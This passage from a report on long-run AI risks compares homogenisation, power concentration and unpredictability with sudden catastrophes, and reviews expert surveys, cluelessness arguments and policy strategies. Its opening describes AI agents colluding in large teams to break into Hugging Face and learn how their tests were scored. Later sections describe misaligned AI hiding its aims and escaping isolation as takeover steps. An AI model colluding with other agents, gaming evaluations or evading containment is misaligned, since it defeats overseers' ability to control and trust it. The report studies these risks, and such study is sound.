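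Cotra, who helped to investigate the incident, had come third among the 421 people in the survey of 2025 forecasts, so she is better than most at anticipating AI. Yet her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she got badly wrong before the investigation. The agents had formed large teams, and most of those that attacked were trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to get the answers to their test. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

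A test of one agent on its own could not have shown any of this. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of agents, from one pair among two agents to more than 719,000 pairs among 1,200.

One commenter on the post thinks "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents might just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks and found that communicating helped. That explains much of what happened, though it fits less well with agents that put their own tasks at risk. Researchers had warned before 2026 that AI agents might collude, but few people seem to have expected it so soon, at that scale and with that much cooperation.

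One company's test is limited evidence of how AI will affect society. OpenAI's agents shared a developer and had very similar tasks, which may have made cooperation easy. Agents from rival companies, working for customers with opposed interests, might cooperate less or cause trouble in other ways, and nobody has yet observed millions of them doing business with each other.

### Is the unpredictable dangerous?

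The difficulty of predicting AI's effects doesn't imply that AI is dangerous, though people often argue from one to the other. Surprises can be good, as when Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a stray mould was killing the bacteria in one of his dishes. If good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large, greater uncertainty doesn't change the expected result.

Uncertainty does harm when losses count for more than gains. Suppose a river's highest level each year averages three metres, and the town has a five-metre wall. If the level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, the river tops the wall in fewer than one year in a hundred. If the standard deviation doubles, the average stays the same but the river tops the wall in about one year in nine, and unusually low water in other years doesn't make up for the floods.

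Unpredictability can be an advantage when losses have a limit. A company that tests ten new drugs can lose no more than the cost of the tests, and one unexpected success can pay for all of them. So it would rather test ten unpredictable drugs than ten it knows to be mediocre.

AI's unpredictable effects are more dangerous when a mistake may be impossible to reverse. A school that tries an AI tutor can drop it after a bad year, so its losses are limited, and a surprising success could spread to other schools. A country that hands its army to AI systems might be unable to take back control. Uncertainty alone doesn't show that a mistake would be irreversible, so that needs a separate argument. But uncertainty adds to the danger, because people can't prepare for a specific harm or tell how close it is.

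Some trends in AI are also fairly regular. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested simple formulas on the prices of 62 technologies and found that prices tended to fall at steady rates, either over time or as production grew. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled. The hydrogen forecasts show that not every price follows such a pattern, but there is good reason to expect a given level of AI ability to keep getting cheaper. Predicting the consequences is much harder. Engineers predicted for decades how many transistors would fit on a chip, but they couldn't use those predictions to work out how teenagers would come to use their phones.

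### What can still be forecast

Long-run predictions hold up best when they are about slow processes. In the late 1950s the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and it had about 6.1 billion. Most of the people who will run governments and companies in 2060 are already alive, and researchers can study how they are learning to work. Power stations, chip factories and army equipment take years to build, which limits how fast some changes can happen.

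Popper's argument doesn't rule out conditional claims either. If machines can replace workers at almost everything and a small group owns them, that group will receive most of the income unless someone redistributes it. This forecast is useful even without a date, although its value depends on how likely those conditions are. Claims about a general pattern can also hold. For example, Salganik, Dodds and Watts could have predicted that downloads would be unequal without predicting which songs would be downloaded most.

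In the near term, it seems likely that writing done with the same few models will continue to be more alike than it would have been without them. Whether people will still think alike in 2100 depends on which models they use, how they feel about sameness and what they invent in response. Economists can say which conditions would lower labour's share of income, but not whether voters in 2070 would accept the result. Forecasts about permanent rule go furthest beyond any track record. No one has systematically scored forecasts over more than a few decades, and Finnveden and colleagues were describing what institutions could do for millions of years.

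## How do these risks compare with specific catastrophe scenarios?

Much of the public argument about AI is about sudden disasters, not slow changes in society. Three disasters come up most often:

- In an engineered pandemic, someone uses AI to help make a pathogen that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. It could reach every continent on ordinary flights before doctors knew what it was.
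- In a major cyberattack, criminals or a hostile state use AI to find flaws in software that many hospitals, banks and power companies share, and shut them all down together. People die because ambulances, heating and payments stop working.
- In a takeover by misaligned AI, capable systems have aims their developers never intended and hide them while people could still correct them. The systems then gain so much control over computers, money or weapons that nobody can stop them.

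| Risk | Severity at worst | Can people reverse it? | Warning time | How clear is the causal path? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of individuality | Weak judgment and little variety across a whole society | Probably, while some people still work unaided | Years or decades, but easy to miss | Early steps tested, later ones not | Heavy users stay varied and decide well without AI |
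| Concentration of knowledge and power | Permanent rule by a few | Yes early on, perhaps not later | Decades for wealth, hours for a coup | Clear for income, disputed for power | Labour's share holds up and rivals stay close |
| Unpredictable effects | Depends on what happens | Depends on what happens | None for a true surprise | No single path | Good social forecasts 10 to 20 years ahead |
| Engineered pandemic | Billions of deaths | Not the deaths, though societies can recover | Days or weeks after release | Spread well understood, AI's contribution less so | AI gives attackers little help, or defences stop outbreaks early |
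| Major cyberattack | Long failure of essential services | Mostly, within weeks or months | Often none | Well understood | Defenders repair flaws faster than attackers use them |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Extinction or permanent loss of control | No | Possibly none | Several untested steps | Very capable systems reliably keep the aims people gave them |

Unpredictability is a property of the future, not an event, so it has no probability of its own. It makes every other estimate less certain, including those for the three disasters.

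Long-run social risks have stronger evidence for their early steps than for the eventual harm, while the reverse is true of an engineered pandemic. Experiments have measured how AI makes stories more alike, but nobody has observed a society become uniform and stay that way. Epidemiologists know how a new virus spreads, and influenza killed roughly 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. They don't know whether anyone will make and release something worse, or how much AI would help them do it.

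Almost every step in an AI takeover scenario is uncertain. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they showed that AI systems can get around attempts to isolate them, which is one early step toward a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that evidence for one step doesn't support the rest. Someone predicting extinction also has to explain why scattered populations could neither adapt nor recover, and few accounts of any AI disaster do this in detail.

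### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of probabilities. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers between rounds after seeing everyone's anonymous answers and reasons. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each panel member had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

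The researchers divided AI's dangers into 24 risks and asked experts to rate only the ones they knew about. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once for business as usual, in which companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. The table shows the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm.

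| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | At least 5% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, including both the pandemic and the cyberattack. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With safeguards, inequality and unemployment stayed at 11%, environmental harm stayed at 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

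The panel thought power centralisation almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. About 80 people rated each risk, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, so the order of the two means little. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong in the same direction, which is a real concern because some members nominated themselves, and people who study a danger for a living may overestimate it.

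Some of the reasoning was also poor. One expert justified a high rating for power centralisation by saying that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, had roughly quadrupled in five years to 38%, but their share was already more than a quarter in 2020.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The panel's percentages look alarming partly because the study defines catastrophe leniently. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy. A single kind of harm was enough because, when a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level that applied, says MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

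Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, enough to count as a catastrophe by the financial measure alone. Losses spread over several years can also count. One expert treated $20 billion a year as the threshold, or $100 billion over five years, and argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks had already passed it. Saeri and colleagues point out that authoritarian lock-in may be far worse than a million deaths, although their scale puts both at the same level. The 18% for power centralisation therefore combines outcomes as different as a large financial loss and a lasting dictatorship, and the study doesn't separate them.

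Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of a catastrophe killing about 800 million people or more by 2030. An expert could accept both sets of figures without contradiction because they describe very different events.

### How the scale treats slow harms

Loss of human agency, which is close to what this reference calls loss of autonomy, was not among the panel's five most severe risks. The panel still gave it, like every other risk, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. One expert gave it 10% under business as usual and 5% with safeguards, citing gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. That is a single opinion, and 127 panel members claimed expertise on the subject, more than for most of the other risks.

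The scale suits this risk badly because it covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to rights and democratic norms, but not the loss of a person's judgment. Experts had to rate the risk by the harms the scale does cover. One reasoned from suicides linked to dependence on chatbots, and another from financial losses. A population that was safe and prosperous but could no longer decide anything for itself might score low on most of the ten harms.

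Homogenisation had no rating of its own either. It appears as one phrase in the definition of a broader risk, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. So the study provides a fairly direct comparison between concentration and sudden disasters, but much less information about the loss of individuality.

### Why the experts' top concerns differed from their ratings

The researchers also asked every expert to pick up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer agree on basic facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth for severity.

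Only experts on overreliance rated its severity, while the whole panel could choose it as a concern. People may pick the risks they hear most about, especially outside their own field. They may also care about harms the severity scale leaves out. One expert who chose overreliance described a silent loss of judgment that reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Such a loss would not raise a severity score much if its worst effects arrived after 2030.

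Concern about a risk also depends on how much attention it gets and when people could still prevent it. One expert who chose loss of agency expected others to neglect it, and thought the best chances to avoid the worst outcomes might all come within five years. Someone can reasonably rank a risk low for the harm expected by 2030 but high as a priority for work before then. The five risks ranked most severe were also nearly tied, with average scores from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

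### Why five years can't stand in for a century

The panel's figures alone are not enough to forecast the risk through 2125. If power centralisation has an independent 18% chance of causing a catastrophe in every five-year period, the chance of at least one catastrophe over twenty periods is about 98%. But suppose the 18% expresses doubt about whether AI can concentrate power that badly at all, and that the catastrophe happens by 2030 if it can and never happens otherwise. The chance over the century is then still 18%.

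The study doesn't show which reading is closer to the truth. The risk itself will also change as models improve and as people build defences or stop building them. The study's short horizon underestimates slow harms the most, just as a five-year study of new smokers would find very little lung cancer. It would also be a mistake to add up the 24 risks, since many overlap and one disaster could count under several headings.

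Estimates of risk over a century exist mainly for sudden disasters. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from misaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that particular causes would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate for AI was 12% among specialists and 2.1% among superforecasters, and for engineered pathogens it was 3% and 0.8%.

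These numbers are based on judgment, and specialists and superforecasters differed on AI by a factor of almost six. No comparable group has estimated the chance that people will lose their individuality by 2100, partly because there is no agreed definition of that loss. Comparing only risks that have numbers therefore leaves this one out, but that doesn't mean it is unlikely.

### What AI researchers and the public worry about

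AI researchers worry a good deal about social harms when a survey names them. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these:

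| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The percentages show how many researchers thought a scenario deserved serious concern, not how likely they thought it was. They are still evidence that researchers, not only outsiders, care about concentrated power.

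The same survey shows how unreliable the probabilities are. Researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others, asked about such an outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. An outcome with one particular cause can't be likelier than the same outcome with any cause, so the difference probably came more from the wording than from anything the researchers knew. Because the questions combined extinction with disempowerment, the answers also don't show how many researchers had a slow decline in mind.

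The public's worries are closer to the worry about individuality. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. In YouGov's polls since 2023, roughly four in ten Americans have also said, when asked, that they are at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. These answers show what people find plausible and unpleasant, but most respondents have no special knowledge of where AI is heading.

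### Which should come first?

People who prioritize preventing extinction usually argue from what is at stake. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between these two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would prevent any future generations.

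A hypothetical example shows how much the duration of slow harms matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone alive dies, and a 50% chance that slow harms make everyone's life 1% worse. Among the 8 billion people alive now, the expected loss is 80 million lives from extinction and the equivalent of 40 million from the slow harms. If we also count future generations, extinction is far worse when the slow harms end after a century and humanity could have lasted for thousands of centuries. But if the slow harms last as long as humanity does, the ratio stays at two to one, and if they also make lives 5% worse instead of 1%, they are the larger problem. The case for prioritising extinction risk over slow harms therefore depends on whether those harms become permanent.

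The other complaint is that slow risks are too vague to test or act on. "People will become more alike" gives no date or amount, whereas a health ministry preparing for a pandemic can buy masks and check whether it has enough. The complaint is fair for much of the writing about society and AI, but not for narrower claims about the variety of essays or labour's share of income, which researchers already measure. Extinction is no easier to test, because nobody could observe the result, so in both cases researchers can only test the steps along the way.

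Those who put slow harms first are right that the mild versions are more likely than specific catastrophes and have already begun. Stories written with ideas from AI are somewhat more alike, and some entry-level jobs may be disappearing. The severe versions, such as permanent rule by a few, have not been observed and are not clearly more likely than a pandemic. An argument exaggerates the danger if it combines the probability of the mild harm with the severity of the extreme one.

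Their better argument is that slow harms make sudden ones more likely. Ord calls anything with this effect an existential *risk factor*, and gives war between great powers as an example. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover this century is 5% if officials can check AI's advice and 8% if they lose that ability. If there is a 50% chance that they lose it, preventing the loss would lower the chance of a takeover by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth as much as removing a separate 1.5% risk of takeover. The link is plausible, since a government that can't question an AI system's advice would struggle to notice that the system was deceiving it. But nobody has measured how strong the link is, and relying on good AI might also help governments catch such deception.

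More evidence would settle only part of this dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk and jobs differed mostly over forecasts and causes. Values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about AI's effects on human relationships. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, offered evidence that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest that evidence, but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good people are looking for.

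Koçak and colleagues also found that 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other, compared with about 26% for relationships. Many people who seem to disagree about relationships could therefore both be right. The same is probably true of people who disagree about the risk to individuality. Better data can show whether people are becoming more alike, but not how much that matters. The study's sample was limited to one podcast's guests, and AI models did the sorting, with human checks on 30 speakers.

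### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics have often said that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits, then said how worried they were about various risks.

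The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the claim that one worry replaces the other.

The study is weaker evidence about politics. Survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, but a parliament has limited time for new laws and a foundation has a limited budget. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. And the immediate harms in the study are already visible, whereas the slow risks in this report are mostly still to come. The slow risks could get less attention than either extinction or immediate harms, because they are less dramatic than extinction and less visible than a biased hiring system.

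### When a slow harm is an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2013 as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic ...". Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions depend on how much of the future people lose and whether they could get it back, and neither mentions speed or deaths.

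By this standard, many sudden disasters don't qualify. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. An engineered pandemic or a cyberattack would have to do much more damage, such as leaving too few survivors to rebuild. A quiet change that kills nobody could also qualify if it permanently closed off most good futures.

Few of the slow harms would meet that standard in their likely forms. Essays that sound alike don't meet it, since people could start writing differently next year. A fall in labour's share of income to 20% would be a huge social change, but voters could still tax and redistribute the rest. Widespread loss of judgment would qualify only if people also lost the ability to relearn it. A regime that nobody could ever remove is a much better candidate, because it would prevent every future its rulers disliked.

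Ord distinguishes permanent bad futures by who wants them. A small group may force one on everyone else, as after a lasting coup. Competition may produce one that nobody wants, which is how Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment. Most people may also want a bad future because they mistake it for a good one. A contented population that had handed all its decisions to AI might be an example of this third kind, at least for those who share Mill's view of judgment.

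Permanence is the hardest part to establish, because after ten years a regime that will last forever looks the same as one that will fall the next year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests more practical questions: whether people still have effective decision rights, whether they could replace the systems they depend on, and whether they have institutions able to revise the arrangement. As long as the answers are yes, handing over more decisions may be unwise, but it is not yet an existential catastrophe.

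### When one remedy makes another risk worse

Restricting powerful AI to a few supervised developers would make misuse and accidents less likely. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of releasing something disastrous over the next decade. With 30 independent developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 26%, but with three it is about 3%. Having only three developers would also leave three companies in control of the technology, and a government that wanted to control it would need only three chief executives to cooperate. The restriction makes society safer overall only if it reduces the danger of misuse and accidents more than it increases the danger of a takeover by people.

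For most risks, the Delphi panel gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the main responsibility for prevention, and gave the public little. But developers and governments are also the groups most likely to end up with too much power. One panellist called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The panel judged that pragmatic safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. The experts were not asked which safeguards they had in mind, so the study can't show whether some would make power more concentrated.

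Other remedies for one risk could also worsen another. If regulators made every assistant pass the same test for safe advice, companies would train their models to give the same answers, and users' views might become more alike. Requiring a person to approve each action would preserve human judgment in a benefits office, but might leave a hospital's network undefended against an attack that takes seconds. The universal surveillance that Bostrom discussed might catch someone planning a pandemic, but it would also let a future autocrat identify his critics.

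These conflicts are weaker when a safeguard covers only the dangerous step. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for sequences from known pathogens, which makes an engineered pandemic harder without anyone reading private conversations or deciding who may use AI. But some suppliers don't check, and a new pathogen might not match any known one. No similarly narrow step exists for a takeover by misaligned AI. Most proposals for preventing one involve control over the largest models or the chips that train them, so these safeguards are the most likely to increase the risk of concentrated power.

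## How should one act when long-run effects cannot be foreseen?

A safeguard that reduces one risk and increases another is worth having only if its effects are good overall. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can judge, even roughly, whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. They call this problem *cluelessness* and think it arises even for an act as small as helping someone across a road.

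### Why small acts may have huge effects

James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. Many acts affect which people will exist, and those people act and have children in turn, so the effects we can foresee are tiny compared with those we can't. If rightness depends on all of an act's actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust also changed who would later exist, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether it was wrong. Since it obviously was, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

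*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a story that shows how a good deed can have bad effects. Johann Kühberger, later in charge of music at Passau cathedral, reportedly said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that most effects of our actions don't fade over time. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and if one of them conceives a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose a kind act has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the kindness itself and equally likely to be good or bad. On average, the total will differ from zero by about 80 times the value of the original act.

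Greaves answers that we should choose by expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't.

This answer relies on a *principle of indifference*, which gives each possibility equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can produce contradictions. The chance that the next book someone takes from a shelf is red seems to be one in two if the options are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if the options are ten colours including red. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits but that nobody can do without it entirely, since doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials.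 Elinor Mason similarly held, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), that the principle has no independent defence but that giving it up would mean giving up practical reasoning altogether.

### When the arguments don't cancel out

Greaves calls these cases *simple* cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. In *complex* cluelessness, there are good reasons to think one option will have better long-run effects and different good reasons to think the other will, but no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Bed nets, for instance, save children from malaria, but they also affect the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Donors who pay for health care may also make citizens less likely to demand it from their own government. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't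 apply.

Asking a chatbot for a recipe involves only simple cluelessness, but most AI policy decisions involve the complex kind. Open-weight models make it harder for a few companies to control AI, but they give more people dangerous abilities. AI advice helps people who can't afford a lawyer, but it may leave the next generation less able to judge advice. Greaves gives large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, as examples of complex cluelessness.

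Greaves also points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people are not paralysed by such choices. She leaves open whether the problem is as deep as it feels. Lok Lam Yim argues in a 2019 note (abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Cluelessness'*) that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes.

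Mogensen's version is stronger because he thinks our evidence is often too poor to support any single probability. He instead uses the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows. Under his *maximality rule*, a person may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value according to every probability in the set. He compares a charity that supplies bed nets with one that grants wishes to sick children at about $7,500 per wish. If some reasonable probabilities imply that the nets make the distant future worse, someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the nets. He also doubts that work to improve the far future, such as reducing the danger from AI, would be obligatory, because nobody has good evidence that it succeeds.

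He admits that he can't prove the reasonable probabilities are so widely spread, and he suspects that the usual rankings of charities are right. The rule also allows someone to pass up a certain gain. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, but if the chance of rain is uncertain enough, the rule allows someone to refuse each bet in turn. A government that applied the rule to AI safeguards one at a time could likewise reject a package that was certain to help.

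### Leaving out what nobody can judge

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better. In its example, a donation can either buy bed nets that save a child from malaria, worth 10 points, or grant a wish, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 points if resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the money goes to the wish, but could be between 30% and 80% if it goes to nets. The total expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. If we leave out future generations, the nets are better because they are worth 10 points and the wish is worth 1.

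This fits common sense about charity but could be a poor guide to AI. In the benefits office example, the gain to claimants was clear and the effect on people's influence in fifty years was not, so bracketing would have favoured buying the AI system. It would have favoured each later handover for the same reason, until people had little influence left. Kollin and colleagues accept that their approach favours the near term. They also accept that it can rank options in a circle, each better than the next, though they describe a way to stop this from leading people into a series of losing choices.

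In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue that in ordinary decisions it is often rational to use simple rules of thumb that ignore much of the information about the distant future. A parent choosing a homework app can reasonably consider only whether it helps her child learn. A parliament deciding whether to automate its army has more reason to think about the long run, because it may not be able to reverse the decision.

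### The value of being able to turn back

Suppose a country could permanently adopt an AI system, with an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 100. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the country should refuse.

Now suppose the country can adopt a reversible version and drop it as soon as harm appears. Making it reversible subtracts 2 points whatever the outcome, but a bad outcome subtracts nothing more. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 2 = +6, so the country should adopt this version, although the chance of a bad outcome is the same.

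The result depends on people noticing the harm in time. If they notice too late, the country loses 100 points, plus the 2 it gave up to be able to turn back.

| Chance of noticing in time | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 100% | +6 |
| 90% | +4 |
| 70% | 0 |
| 50% | −4 |
| 0% | −14 |

Below 70%, the country is better off refusing even the reversible version. Slow social harms pose this difficulty because, as Collingridge warned, they may become visible only once institutions depend on the technology.

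The calculation also stops giving a single value if nobody knows the exact probabilities. Suppose we know only that the chance of a bad outcome is between 5% and 40%. If people always notice a bad outcome in time to reverse it, the reversible version is worth between +4 and +7.5, so it is still a good choice. But if the chance of noticing could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the value could be anything from −24 to +7. Under Mogensen's rule, the country could then reasonably adopt the system or refuse it.

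Better monitoring can help a lot in such cases. With the original 80% and 20% chances, raising the chance of noticing from 50% to 90% is worth 8 points. The benefits office could have its clerks decide one claim in ten, chosen at random, without AI. The office could then compare the system's decisions with theirs, and some people would remain able to do the work, but those claimants would wait longer.

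Planners who can't assign probabilities sometimes use *robust satisficing*, choosing an option that does well enough across many plausible futures, even if another would be best in the most likely one. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) examines its use in methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how analysts use the first test results to invent new options, such as a different arrangement of walls, and then test again.

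In the example, the reversible version scores +8 if all goes well, −2 if people catch the harm, and −102 if they miss it. Planners using this method would look for a version with a smaller worst loss, such as a trial in one region. But someone still has to decide which futures to test and how large a loss is acceptable.

### Repairing harm as it appears

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They favour resilience, meaning measures that limit harm and help people recover from it, over restricting AI to a few trusted developers. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points that could fail.

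Resilience suits unpredictable effects because people can keep backups and trained staff without knowing what will go wrong. Resilience also requires regulators who can change course. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI rules as provisional and judging them by their effects on the whole system instead of by whether companies follow procedures. A regulator could track whether students' essays across a country were growing more alike, which no single company's paperwork would show. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that policymakers need the resources to act early and on a larger scale when necessary.

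Spare capacity costs money every year, and lobbyists can try to loosen rules that were made easy for regulators to tighten. Resilience is also a poor answer to anything people can't undo, such as a regime that nobody can remove. Adoption may not stay slow, either. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US census figures in which AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. Using AI is far from depending on it, but a rise of nine percentage points in seven months leaves regulators little time to act.

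### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators can reveal a danger, but this doesn't slow development unless someone acts on their findings.

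The usual objection to slowing down is that a company that does it alone will fall behind. A Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times in June 2026 made this point about Anthropic, which had said that slowing AI would probably be good if it were possible. The columnist wanted a global agreement, centred on China and the United States, under which companies would test AI before release, as drug companies test medicines. Owners, managers and officials would also be liable for damage.

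Testing before release works better for dangerous abilities than for social effects. A laboratory can check whether a model helps people build weapons, but not whether a generation that grows up with it will have good judgment at forty. If rival companies agree to hold back their products, they could use the deal to protect their profits, which is why competition law generally prohibits such agreements.

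Delaying AI also delays its benefits. If AI would lead to a medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year, each year of delay means 100,000 more deaths. A slowdown gives people time, but this helps only if they use it and if the right thing slows down. Suppose a harm takes eight years to become visible and a ministry comes to depend on AI within five. If slower adoption stretched those five years to ten, people would have two years to react before the ministry depended on AI. Holding back newer models would not delay that dependence if the ministry's present system were already good enough to depend on. Slowing the development of new models therefore works better against sudden new dangers than against people growing more alike through models they already use.

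### Spreading control

Governments could instead try to keep AI varied and spread control of it widely. Suppose a benefits office uses two systems, each of which gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of claims. They disagree on 18%, and clerks can check those. If both systems make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the second system doesn't help clerks find errors. The evidence that rival models give similar answers makes this a serious problem. Buyers would need to look for systems with different training data or methods, as well as use many suppliers.

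Public computing power could help universities and smaller groups build such systems. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model they trained on a national supercomputer. That machine has roughly 10,000 AI chips, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's supply. Public projects on this scale can add variety and keep expertise outside companies, but their models can't match the strongest ones.

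Limits on exclusive use of AI matter more when the risk is that a few people will hold too much power. A law could bar any one official from commanding all of an army's AI systems, or give a parliament's auditors tools as good as the government's. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the most dangerous AI abilities would spread control without spreading the abilities. However, approval would be slow in an emergency, and the safeguard would fail if the bodies colluded.

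| Strategy | Most useful against | Main cost | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and ordinary regulation | Harm that people can notice and repair | Spare staff, backups and changing rules | Harm is permanent or goes unnoticed |
| Slowing development | New abilities that arrive before defences | Delayed benefits | Rivals carry on or people waste the time |
| Variety and dispersed control | Shared mistakes and concentrated power | Duplicate systems and more chances for misuse | Different systems make the same mistakes |

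Governments can combine these strategies, but the first and third are easier to start with because one country can adopt much of them alone. They are also easier to justify under deep uncertainty, because a trained clerk or a second supplier is useful in many possible futures, while a long delay is a mistake if the danger turns out to be small.

### Should regulators make AI less accurate?

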